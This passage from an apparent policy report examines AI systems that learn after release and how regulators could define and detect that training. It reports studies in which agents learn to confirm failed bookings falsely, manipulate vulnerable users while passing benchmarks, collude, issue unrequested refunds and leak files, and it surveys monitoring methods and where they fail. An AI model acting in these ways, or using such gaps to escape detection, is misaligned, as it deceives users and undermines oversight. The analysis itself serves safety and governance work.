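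When Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that agents became less safe after purely harmless practice, because the final tests differed. Zhao and colleagues used harmful requests, and Mao and colleagues used harmless ones. Ordinary experience seems to make an agent more likely to comply with a harmful request, but agents rarely do harm during a harmless one unless their past experience includes a bad example.

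In two of the combinations, just three malicious tasks raised harm in new sessions from 16.0% to 35.3%, and nine raised it to 41.3%. The 16.0% starting point is hard to reconcile with the 1.5% in the harmless-only control, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

The researchers' defence checks each skill when the agent writes it and again when the agent retrieves it. On one of the agents, it cut harm from 21.3% to 4.0% but also lowered success on harmless new-session tasks from 53.3% to 40.7%. A gentler version cut harm to 5.3% and kept success at 52.0%.

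### Following the payoffs

Experience can also make an agent do less. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave models mathematics problems and let them either reason directly, with a penalty of 0.2 units, or use a coding tool, with a penalty of 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one. Using the tool therefore gives a higher expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than about 42 percentage points (0.5/1.2) on an easy problem, or 10 points (0.5/5.0) on a hard one.

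The models first worked through easy problems, with a record of choices and rewards in the prompt, and learned to skip the tool. They then skipped it on hard problems too. Over five rounds, a version of Qwen3-4B that the researchers had trained to use the tool went from using it on 57.3% of hard problems to 17.2%, and its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. The original model's accuracy fell only from 54.8% to 50.3%, so the model with extra training ended up less accurate. Tool use fell over several rounds, which looks more like steady drift than the tipping point the paper describes.

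In a second experiment, eight copies of Qwen3-8B chose each round whether to collude. The colluders' capital grew by 20% if enough copies colluded and shrank by 20% otherwise. Each copy could see what the others had done. When two or four colluders were enough, collusion spread over three rounds, even among copies trained to avoid it. When six or eight were needed, early failures reduced collusion, often to almost nothing.

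These were small models playing short games with invented payoffs. The results suggest that the direction of drift depends on what the environment rewards, so a regulator would need to know what feedback a product receives as well as how it learns.

### Training on user ratings

When a system learns from user ratings, its users are its training environment. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly retrained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Their main model, Llama-3-8B, had already received ordinary safety training. Within a few rounds, it learned to tell users that a booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed, because users could not see the error and rated the false confirmation highly.

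In simulated therapy conversations, the researchers made only 2% of users "gameable", meaning they rewarded the model for encouraging a harmful habit. The model learned to recognise these users from cues about their character and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Its scores on standard benchmarks for flattery and toxicity matched the original model's.

That last result shows that the frozen-copy test can detect a difference only on tasks where the difference affects behaviour. If 2% of users are gameable, a random sample of 100 conversations would include none of them 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰), and a general benchmark may include none.

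Williams and colleagues then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the retrained model began talking users out of booking. Larger models, with up to 27 billion weights, also became more harmful. The study used simulated users, which the researchers defended by arguing that a small minority of real people giving such feedback would be enough to cause the harm.

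### The GPT-4o update

Five months later, OpenAI had a milder version of the problem with real users, which it describes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, each with new post-training. The April 2025 update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them was an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

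Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. In an invented example, suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than a frank one on the main signal and 0.5 higher on user ratings. If the main signal has all the weight, training discourages flattery. If the main signal has a weight of 0.7 and user ratings 0.3, the flattering answer scores 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.01 higher overall, and training begins to favour it, even if no one intended that.

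OpenAI's automated tests before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured flattery, and the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. The company launched because of the positive user signals and later called that the wrong decision.

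An A/B test is a frozen-copy comparison in which the old model is the frozen copy. This one failed because it measured users' approval, which the new reward was training the model to win. A comparison needs to measure at least one outcome that the reward does not include.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions as well as flattering people. It changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users.

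OpenAI then committed to treating problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. It also promised to add flattery tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, offer some updates to volunteers first, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be small.

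OpenAI could withdraw this update because every user had the same checkpoint and the company still had the old one. Rolling back the model would not remove lessons that had built up in millions of separate memory stores.

### Safeguards that learn

Learning during use can also make a system safer. In *SafeCoEvo*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) froze the model that does the work and let the safeguards around it learn. After each task, the system revises a set of written safety rules, memories, skills and permissions. Less often, it retrains a small "guard" model that judges whether a proposed action is safe. The guard is penalised for missing unsafe actions and, less heavily, for blocking safe ones, so it cannot score well by blocking everything.

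On a stream of 1,024 tasks, a static version of the system had unsafe outcomes on 28.4% and completed 43.8% successfully. When only the written safeguards were updated, the figures were 18.0% and 75.2%. When the guard also learned, they were 14.0% and 76.1%. On 300 held-out tasks, many from unfamiliar scenarios, the full system had 7.7% unsafe outcomes, compared with 74.7% for the bare model. Updating only the written safeguards also gave 7.7%, so most of the benefit came from the written safeguards rather than the guard's weights.

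After every task, the system received feedback from the benchmark on whether the outcome had been safe. Real operators seldom get such reliable feedback, and an agent that learned from user ratings instead could learn the same bad behaviour as the refunding agent. The MIRI draft would count only the retraining of the guard as a training run, although the written revisions changed behaviour more.

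### The four parts of agency

The clearest evidence of growth is in initiative, which has grown mostly through memory. Shao and colleagues' agents offered refunds that nobody had requested, and Mao and colleagues' agents sent out private files during routine jobs. The frozen versions never or almost never did these things. Both studies counted unrequested actions only when they were harmful, so they do not measure what share of all actions the agents took unasked. By contrast, retraining on live feedback reduced initiative in Cursor's Tab and, until Cursor fixed the reward, in Composer.

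Memory clearly carries behaviour from one session to the next, but the agents in Mao and colleagues' experiment carried over a procedure, not a goal. None of these experiments checked whether an agent resumes an unfinished job in a later session, which would be easy to test on any product with memory.

An agent's range of actions grows almost by definition when it writes tools and keeps them, or when a system like SafeCoEvo revises its own permissions. Shao and colleagues measured how safe such tools were, but not how much more the agents could do with them. Han and colleagues' models had the same tool throughout and used it less and less, so having more tools does not guarantee that an agent will use them.

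There is only indirect evidence on whether learning during use lets a system complete longer tasks unaided. Task success often rises with experience, as it did in SafeCoEvo and in 15 of Mao and colleagues' 21 combinations. However, those tasks were of fixed difficulty, so the results don't show whether a system that could manage an hour's work at release could manage a day's work a year later. An evaluator could test this with METR's method by running its tasks on both the frozen release and a copy with a year of accumulated learning. None of the studies here did so, and their longest runs lasted hundreds or about a thousand steps. Regulators therefore have good evidence that learning in use can weaken a system's refusals, but very little on whether it can make a system with limited autonomy into a capable agent.

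## Which kinds of learning after release count as training

An agent that has learned from its memory store to hand out refunds no longer behaves like the system its developer declared. A training declaration covers only training, so whether the developer must report the change depends on whether filling the store counts as training.

There are three plausible tests for what counts as training. Under a weights test, training is whatever changes the model's weights. Under a compute test, it is all computation that adds to what the model can do. Under a selection test, it is any change that is kept because it improved results, even if it is only a line in a text file. The tests usually give the same answer before release, since pre-training and reinforcement learning change weights, use compute and keep what works, but they often give different answers after release.

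### Changes to the weights

The MIRI draft counts learning as training if it changes the model's weights. Officials can apply this test without judging what a model can do, because they only need to establish whether the weights have changed. The compute used is also easy to estimate, since each training step needs a known number of operations per weight. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) first ask whether a technique directly updates the final model's weights. If it does, they count it, even when most of the weights stay frozen, so a small adapter trained after release would count.

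The main objection is that this test ignores memory. Shao and colleagues' coding agent went from refusing nearly every harmful request to refusing about half, with no change to its weights. An operator can escape the test by storing what the system learns in a file instead of in the weights, and may have good engineering reasons to do that anyway. Erben and colleagues expect any definition to reward designs that comply technically while defeating its purpose.

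The test also covers changes that no one would call learning. Quantisation alters nearly every weight by storing it with fewer digits, so that the model can run on cheaper hardware. MIRI's wording excludes such changes by covering only processes that "optimize" the weights, but that makes other cases doubtful. WASP, for example, gives each user's copy of the model new weights without running any optimisation for that user.

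### Compute that adds to capability

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a compute test instead of a list of methods, because methods are too varied and change too fast to list. Their general rule is that providers should count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities".

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, learned by playing itself. According to Erben and colleagues, generating each move of self-play took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and training on that move took about 10^11, so counting only weight updates would leave out 99.8% of the compute. They therefore also ask whether a computation creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Self-play does, because the positions were useful mainly to the version of the program that produced them. But they leave out the compute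 used to make a general dataset of rated answers, because any developer could reuse the dataset.

The compute test is flawed because capability does not rise in proportion to compute. Erben and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion weights that improved from 45% to 68% on school mathematics problems after extra training that used about 2% of its original compute. The lessons that raised DeepSeek-V3.1's score on the AIME by five points took less than 10^20 FLOP. A threshold high enough to exclude routine updates will also exclude changes like these.

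An earlier paper of the same name, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), acknowledged that fine-tuning can add a lot of capability but recommended counting only the large pre-training run, because pre-training compute follows the known scaling laws and a single count is much easier to keep. This was reasonable when post-training used very little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning used about 1% as much compute as pre-training for Meta's Llama 3 405B. For DeepSeek-R1, a later reasoning model, post-training took about 20% of the budget. Counting only pre-training would also exclude every update after release.

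### Changes kept because they worked

The case for the selection test rests on regulators' dislike of agentic RL for rewarding a system for practising long tasks and keeping the habits that succeed. The text version of GRPO also does this, and it matches ordinary GRPO until the step that changes the weights. Both leave a system that behaves differently because of what earned a reward, so if one is training, it is hard to see why the other isn't.

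A version of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used the even broader concept of a "post-training modification", which meant changing a model's capabilities by any means. According to the state Assembly's analysis, that included fine-tuning, removing safeguards, and giving the model access to tools or data. Connecting a model to a calendar would have counted as a modification. The selection test is narrower, since the calendar counts only if the system or its operator kept it because results improved.

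Even so, it is hard to stop the test from covering ordinary work. Under it, a company that tries two prompts and keeps the better one has trained its system. GEPA does the same thing automatically with thousands of attempts, and there is no obvious number between two and thousands where training begins. Every customer with a memory store could also have to file with the regulator. Limiting the duty to automated loops that a provider runs seems the most workable option, though it would leave out agents that people run on their own machines.

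A better wording would cover any lasting change that a system writes or keeps in response to a judgement of results. Requiring that a change be kept because it improved results would, strictly speaking, exclude ReasoningBank, which writes lessons after a judge scores an attempt, from failures as well as successes, and deletes none of them. "Improved" also has to mean improved by whatever score the system uses. Shao and colleagues' agents followed the example of refunds that had earned good ratings, and the business was worse off.

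An update's purpose would be a poor guide to its effects, though sorting updates by purpose would reduce the number of filings. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) groups continual learning with changes that respond to shifts in deployment, and puts changes that add functionality in a separate group. Zhao and colleagues' agents saved lessons only to do harmless tasks better, but then complied with more harmful requests.

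### What the EU counts

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. According to Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the total includes compute used in activities meant to enhance the model's capabilities "prior to deployment", such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

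The Commission's guidelines seem to go further. Under paragraph 23, any later development by the provider, before or after release, is part of the same model's lifecycle and doesn't create a new model. Under paragraphs 118 to 122, the Commission uses the compute test for the 10^25 threshold, counting all compute that contributes to capability, and in particular any that directly contributes to weight updates. For models below that level, it uses the weights test and counts only compute that directly contributes to updates. Both counts exclude compute for things such as safety testing, training separate reward models, and experiments that help only through what people learn from them.

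If "prior to deployment" is a limit, compute stops counting on the day of release. Paragraph 23 keeps a provider responsible for its model after release, but combined with this limit it would also exclude the model's later training from the total. All of Cursor's checkpoints would be one model that the company deployed once, so every later update would come after deployment. If each checkpoint were a new model instead, each update would come before that checkpoint's deployment and would count, along with all the compute behind the weights it started from.

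The Commission probably doesn't intend to exclude live retraining. In paragraph 31 it tells providers that expect to stay below 10^25 to monitor their compute throughout the model's entire lifecycle, and to notify it if the total will pass the threshold. Monitoring after release would have little point if compute used then didn't count. Recital 111 also describes what the total "includes", which leaves room for other things. So the better reading is that live retraining counts. But the guidelines aren't binding, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. A provider whose live updates took it past 10^25 would have a reasonable argument from the recital that those updates don't count.

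The threshold matters less for documentation. Providers of general-purpose models must keep their technical documentation up to date throughout the model's lifecycle, whatever the compute total. The documentation covers items listed by the European Commission, such as the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy use. This is the nearest thing in force to a training declaration, and online RL by the provider would have to appear in it. Regulators see it only on request. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from this duty.

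A different rule applies when someone other than the provider does the training. That person becomes a provider only if the change is significant, and the Commission's rough test is whether the new training uses more than a third of the original training compute. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion weights trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. A user who retrained all its weights on a million tokens of conversation every day would take about 3,000 years to reach a third of the original compute. People who run OpenClaw-RL at home are therefore well below the threshold, as are nearly all businesses that fine-tune a model.

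Per-user copies on a provider's servers are harder to classify. When a copy takes a learning step on a customer's text, the customer supplies the data and the provider's software does the training. The Commission says control of the weights may be an important factor, which points to the provider. Paragraph 23 would then apply to each learning step, if an automatic step counts as "development".

The imaginary completion tool might fall outside these rules. The Commission treats a model that generates text, including code, as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) records that the consultation draft had proposed 10^22. The tool took 3 × 10^23, but the Commission makes an exception for models that can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech, and a real completion tool would often qualify. If learning after release made the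 tool general, the provider would lose the exception without having crossed any compute threshold, and neither the provider nor the Commission could detect the change from the compute total.

In 2026, officials argued mainly about how high the threshold should be. The Commission listed a review of it among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would soon pass 10^25 and that the Commission had not committed to an update, despite pressure from experts and governments. In May, the Commission's website still had the July 2025 guidelines. The "AI Omnibus" amendments postponed some rules for high-risk systems, but enforcement for general-purpose models began on 2 August as planned,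 according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). None of these reports mentions a change to what providers must count, which matters more for learning after release than how high the threshold is.

### What California counts

California's SB 53 covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. This total includes compute for the original training run and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning ..." that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* also describes the threshold as cumulative.

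The definition is clearer than the EU text because it names reinforcement learning and has no cut-off at deployment, so the compute used in a year of online RL goes into the total. Planned training also matters, since a "frontier developer" is someone who "has used, or intends to use" more than the threshold amount of compute to train a model. A developer that started just below the threshold and planned years of live updates would have trouble arguing that it was not covered.

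SB 53's definition counts modifications that the developer applies, so training by users on their own machines doesn't add to the developer's total. The definition doesn't specify what makes a modification "material". It would be strange to call a memory store a modification of the foundation model, because the store is separate and doesn't change the model. Under SB 1047's definition, access to stored data could have counted. According to the California Legislature's analysis, the state's technology department must recommend every year whether to update SB 53's definitions, with the first assessment due by 1 January 2027.

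### A year of live updates in FLOP

The following numbers are illustrative, though Cursor does describe drawing on billions of tokens for each of its five-hour cycles. Suppose a model uses P = 10^11 weights for each token, and each cycle trains on D = 5 × 10^9 tokens. If the model keeps groups of weights that take turns, P includes only the active ones. The Commission's approximation for large language models is C = 6PD, so

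C = 6 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^9 = 3 × 10^21 FLOP per cycle

The 6 is the sum of two operations per weight for the forward pass, which produces the prediction, and four for the backward pass, which calculates the gradients. A year has about 1,750 five-hour cycles, so the annual total is about 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

If the updates count as one run, they pass the MIRI draft's reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP in the fourth cycle, less than a day after they begin, and its post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in about a week. If each cycle counts as a separate run, none passes either one, because no cycle exceeds 3 × 10^21 FLOP. The draft's articles on definitions and training limits have no rule for adding cycles together.

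The hardware would be easier to notice than the paperwork. Compute also equals the number of chips times the running time, peak speed and utilisation. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second, and Erben and colleagues put typical utilisation in training between 20% and 60%. At 40%, finishing 3 × 10^21 FLOP in five hours takes about 420 chips. Under the MIRI draft, a cluster that size would have to be in a monitored facility, so inspectors would at least know it existed. Current law has no equivalent requirement. The EU, the United States and Britain all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), and none can independently check whether a developer has avoided a threshold by fine-tuning or splitting up its training.

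Under the EU's cumulative rule, a model that had used 6 × 10^24 FLOP before release would pass 10^25 after about nine months of updates, assuming that compute after release counts. The updates alone would take 19 years to reach California's threshold of 10^26. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, so a provider that reported 2 × 10^25 FLOP for a larger model before release could run the loop for a year and its original figure would still be accurate enough.

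These figures leave out the compute used to serve users. Online RL learns from the model's own responses, which take forward passes to produce. By the reasoning that Erben and colleagues apply to AlphaGo Zero, those passes count as training compute because the current checkpoint had to generate the data. At two operations per weight for each token, generating 5 × 10^9 tokens takes 10^21 FLOP, which raises each cycle from 3 × 10^21 to 4 × 10^21 FLOP.

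The total could be far higher. Under the Commission's rule for private synthetic data, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. Suppose the provider trains on a tenth of the tokens it serves, and serving takes 10^22 FLOP per cycle. Counting all of that compute would bring the cycle's total to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and the updates alone would pass 10^25 FLOP in a little over five months.

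However, AlphaGo Zero played itself only to learn, whereas a coding assistant's users would have asked for their answers anyway. On that view, online RL adds almost no serving compute, and counting all of it would penalise providers for serving customers. A reasonable middle course is to count only the passes behind interactions that were used in an update. Erben and colleagues want to count inference that is part of the training pipeline but not inference that happens downstream, and in online RL the same computation is both. A declaration could report training and serving compute separately, so that officials could use either total. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed existing threshold regimes and found that all of them attach duties to training compute and none to inference.

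Supervised learning from users is easier to classify. Echo's data does not depend on which checkpoint was running, so serving that checkpoint would not count as training, but the fine-tuning would.

### The tests applied to four kinds of learning

| Kind of learning | Weights test | Compute test | Selection test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online RL | Yes | Yes, with serving compute in dispute | Yes |
| Test-time training | Yes for the running copy, no for the shipped file | Yes, but little for any one copy | No if the weights reset, arguable if they persist |
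| Remembered facts | No | No | Usually no |
| Stored strategies | No | Only if "capability" includes the scaffold's | Yes |

Test-time training is hard to classify in every column. A weights test has to specify which weights count. If only the declared file counts, a method such as the one in *In-Cell Learning* is not training, because it leaves that file unchanged. If the running copy counts, a model that updates itself every thousand tokens and then resets is training whenever it processes a long document. Filing declarations for those updates would be pointless because they don't last. It would make more sense to declare the method and its reset before release, and to treat removing the reset as a new kind of training.

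The compute column depends on how to add up the copies. A million copies of Tandon and colleagues' small model could together pass the MIRI draft's reporting threshold, but no copy benefits from what the others read. Erben and colleagues' treatment of merged models offers a sensible analogy. They count the shared base once and add the compute spent on each version. By analogy, the total for a copy that never merges is the base plus the tiny amount of compute spent on its own reading. If the provider later pooled the copies' changes into a new checkpoint, all the compute behind those changes would count together. Even for a single copy, about two thirds of the compute spent on reading is the forward pass that reads the document for the user, so the dispute over serving compute applies here too.

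Under the selection test, weight updates that are later reset are not a lasting change. Updates that persist are harder to classify. Each update lowers the model's error in predicting the user's text, which is a kind of improvement, but nobody has judged whether a task went well. A model that learned from all its own work would learn to predict its failures as readily as its successes. Selection is clearly taking place once the system trains only on attempts that a judge accepted, as Kongsilp's simulated agents did each night.

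For stored strategies, the entry in the compute column depends on the difference between a model and a system. The Commission's total concerns the model's capabilities, and the AI Act treats a model as one component of an AI system, so the compute an agent uses to judge its attempts and write notes improves the system without changing the model. One could argue the opposite, because the Commission's exclusion for "lessons learnt by humans" does not mention lessons that a model wrote down. The answer makes little practical difference, because an operator can collect useful strategies with too little compute for any regulator to notice. This is a reason not to rely on the compute test for memory, even if the Commission decided that it applied.

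A correction falls between a remembered fact and a strategy. If a programmer mentions that prices are in cents and the tool saves a note of this, the note records a fact, and nobody has judged any results. If the tool writes 19.99, the programmer rejects it, and the tool then saves the same note, the note exists because of a bad result. The two notes could have identical text, so an inspector could tell them apart only if the store recorded why each entry was saved.

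An unfinished plan, such as the completion tool's plan to rewrite a module, is the most awkward entry. Saving it changes no weights, takes almost no compute and involves no judgement of results, so it would not count as training under any of the three tests. To stop the tool from resuming such plans, a regulator would need a rule about what the scaffold may store and resume.

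## Detecting changes in a system after release

A rule about what a system may learn or store will work only if an inspector can tell when the system has changed. The inspector could examine the model file, the chips that run it, the answers it gives, or the notes and software around it. Some of these checks need the operator's full cooperation, while others need only a paid account.

### Fingerprints of the weights

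A cryptographic hash is a short number calculated from a file of any size. Changing one digit of one weight produces an unrelated hash, and finding two different files with the same hash is impractical. If a declaration includes the hash of the checkpoint the developer tested, an inspector can hash the file on a server and compare the two hashes.

However, the file on disk may not be the one used to answer customers. Hardware attestation reduces this doubt. Some processors can run code in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that even the machine's administrators cannot read or modify. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the processor hashes the code loaded there and signs the result with a key that can be traced to the manufacturer. Someone can then check remotely which code the machine started with.

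A server loads the weights after it has started, so basic attestation does not cover them. Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts models in such environments, describes a solution that splits the weights into four-kilobyte blocks, hashes each one, and combines the hashes level by level until one root hash remains. The root hash goes into the startup settings, which the attestation covers. The operating system then checks every block as the server reads it and refuses any that do not match. Preparing a 554-gigabyte model this way took about 13 minutes.

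*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that also runs the safety test inside the environment, which signs a statement linking the result to the model's hash. A user can later confirm that the model answering them is the one that produced that result. This would supply the link that was missing from all 13 providers' documents in the ICML review.

These checks mostly stop once the weights are in the chips' memory. NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at startup, so a copy that used test-time training would pass. Attestation would cover the code that performs the learning step, but someone would have to read that code to know what it does.

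An inspector who holds a trusted copy of the declared checkpoint can check the deployed system's answers against it. *DiFR* (2025) reruns a prompt on the trusted copy with the same random seed and compares the tokens. Within 300 tokens, it could almost perfectly detect a model whose weights the operator had compressed to four bits each. The same comparison might reveal a deployed model that had updated itself since startup, although the paper did not test that.

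Cursor's five-hour cycle would produce about 1,750 new hashes a year. At Tinfoil's speed, one machine could prepare them all in around 16 days, so the computation is feasible. But each hash shows only that something changed, not what the model learned.

An inspector could learn more from a record of how each checkpoint was produced from the last. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the provider saves intermediate results during fine-tuning and commits to their hashes. A checker later picks some layers and training steps, recomputes only those in a trusted environment, and compares the results. For a system that learns during deployment, this could confirm that the declared training code and data produced the new checkpoint. However, the provider would have to keep users' data for the check, and the check would not show what the model had learned from that data.

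The technology for proving which model version is running is partly ready. Researchers at the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a meeting on verifying AI development, considered such proof feasible and commercially useful, and Anthropic has committed to building a prototype. Cohere, another AI developer, already offers customers attestation of its hosted models. But trusted environments generally cannot yet run the most powerful models at scale, because the models' weights take up several terabytes, and users still have to trust the chip manufacturer.

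A customer with no special access can also detect changes. Some providers return the probabilities that the model gave to its most likely next tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models the letter "x" and compared the average probabilities over time. On models with up to eight billion weights, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two other methods. Over more than four months, the researchers found 37 likely changes across 189 live services.

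Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found that only 23% of the services they could reach on one large marketplace returned token probabilities. Their method for detecting changes needs only the text of the answers. It searches for prompts on which two next tokens are almost equally likely, so that a tiny change in the weights can change which one the model produces. It costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods.

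Neither method identifies what changed, and new server software can also trigger an alarm. If a developer had declared its completion tool frozen, an alarm would be a good reason to ask questions. For a product declared to retrain live, the alarm could go off every five hours and would give the regulator no new information.

### Watching the chips

Hashes help only with models that inspectors know about. To find undeclared training, inspectors would have to watch the chips, an approach that both of the main surveys of verification methods discuss. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six layers of checks: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors for signals such as power use, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. They warn that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of these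 technologies.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubted that power measurements alone could distinguish training from inference if a well-funded state wanted to hide its training. They thought this would be more feasible if inspectors first recorded the chips doing approved work and later looked for departures from that recording. They also suggested limiting the bandwidth between groups of about 128 chips, the kind of restriction the MIRI draft relies on.

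Training and inference differ physically. Inference uses only the forward pass, while training adds a backward pass and then an update that writes new weights to memory. Memory speed limits the update, so the chip's power use dips briefly. In a large training run, thousands of chips also pause together about once a second to exchange gradients, so the whole building's power use rises and falls regularly. During inference, power use varies irregularly with user demand.

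Until 2026 there was little evidence on how well inspectors could use these differences. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, memory use and data traffic, sampled once a second. Their classifier identified training with 98.2% accuracy across 1,404 runs on nine chip models, without access to the weights or data. The method needs tamper-proof readings, which would require new security features in the hardware.

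A sensor outside the chip can detect training. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The weight update was the clearest sign of training.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested the approach that Scher and Thiergart favoured, using a detector given only recordings of approved work. The detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But it depended heavily on the quality of the recordings. An incomplete set could make it raise alarms almost constantly, which an inspector would notice. Other faults in the recordings made it miss every episode without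 raising any alarm. Inspectors can catch some of these faults by running known training and checking that the detector raises an alarm.

Power measurements of a whole building are less certain. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that a meter taking two readings a second could detect at least 96% of large training runs that nobody was trying to hide, with a 1% false-alarm rate. They used simulated data, and their method detects a regular rhythm in power use that some other industrial loads also have.

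Reinforcement learning makes detection harder because much of the work is generating text. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, measured generation at 49% to 58% of the time in each training step, and cite other measurements from about 70% to over 90%. Generation uses the same software as a deployed model. Some systems also run generation and weight updates on separate machines at the same time, according to *ReFlow* (2026). A sensor on a machine that only generates text would correctly record inference, even though that inference is part of training.

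In online RL, the model generates its training text while serving customers, so only the updates look like training. In the earlier illustration, the updates occupied about 420 chips. Baker and colleagues designed their layers for activities that use thousands of chips for several months, so updates on about 420 chips could be too small for those layers to detect.

Test-time training would be harder still to detect, because tiny updates would run on the same chips that serve users. Rahman and Tajdari's first classifier detected only 52% to 60% of the runs that mixed training into inference, a category that included online learning. After they retrained it on other examples, it detected 87% to 100%. They did not test the methods that reset a model after each document.

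Even perfect classification would show only that training is happening, not whether a reward is given for one suggestion or an afternoon of work. It would also miss learning through memory, which uses only inference.

### Repeating the same tests

Behavioural tests can show what an update did. The evaluator gives each version the same tasks and compares the results. Abbas and colleagues propose a simple statistic for two successive versions:

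D = P(g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x))

Here g_t(x) is the kind of outcome version t chose for request x, such as answering, declining, passing the request to someone else or authorising an action. A high D is not necessarily bad, but the evaluator can use it to choose which requests to read. D does not detect changes in what the answers say, so the evaluator would also score them for correctness.

Comparing each version only with the one before it can miss a large change that builds up in small steps. Suppose the completion tool edits files nobody mentioned in 2% of tasks at release, and every update adds 0.01 percentage points. After a year and 1,750 updates, the rate is 19.5%. An evaluator who runs 1,000 tasks on each version would expect 20 such edits at release and 195 at the end of the year. But each update adds only a tenth of an edit on average, while chance typically moves the difference between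 two versions by about six. To have even a 50% chance of detecting one step, the evaluator would need about 16 million tasks per version.

Comparing each version with a frozen copy of the release works much better, because the gap between them keeps growing. After about 145 updates, or a month, a single comparison has a 50% chance of finding a rise of at least two standard errors, a common threshold. But chance alone produces a rise that large in about 2.3% of comparisons, or about 40 false alarms in a year of testing every update.

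A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart detects gradual drift faster by adding up small excesses. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) uses one to catch simulated drift in a model's fairness. For the completion tool, the evaluator could add the number of unrequested edits in each test, minus 25, to a running total and reset the total to zero whenever it turns negative. The tests average 20 edits at release, so the total stays near zero. As the average rises past 25, the total starts to climb. An alarm set to go off at a total of 25 would do so by about the 70th update, two weeks after release, and false alarms would be rare.

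This schedule requires 1.75 million task runs a year. At a hypothetical price of ten cents each, they would cost $175,000, which a large provider could afford. Tests of autonomy would cost far more because their tasks are long. An eight-hour test would not finish within a five-hour cycle, so evaluators would have to test a sample of versions and accept a delay.

Small undeclared changes can accumulate even when each update is approved separately. In *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026), a developer declares which requests an update should affect and certifies that behaviour changes on no more than a small share, ε, of the others. After T updates, the undeclared change could be as large as T × ε. If ε is 0.1%, this limit reaches 100% after 1,000 updates, which takes about seven months at one update every five hours. Actual drift would usually be smaller, because updates often affect the same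 requests or undo one another, but the developer cannot establish that from the certificates alone.

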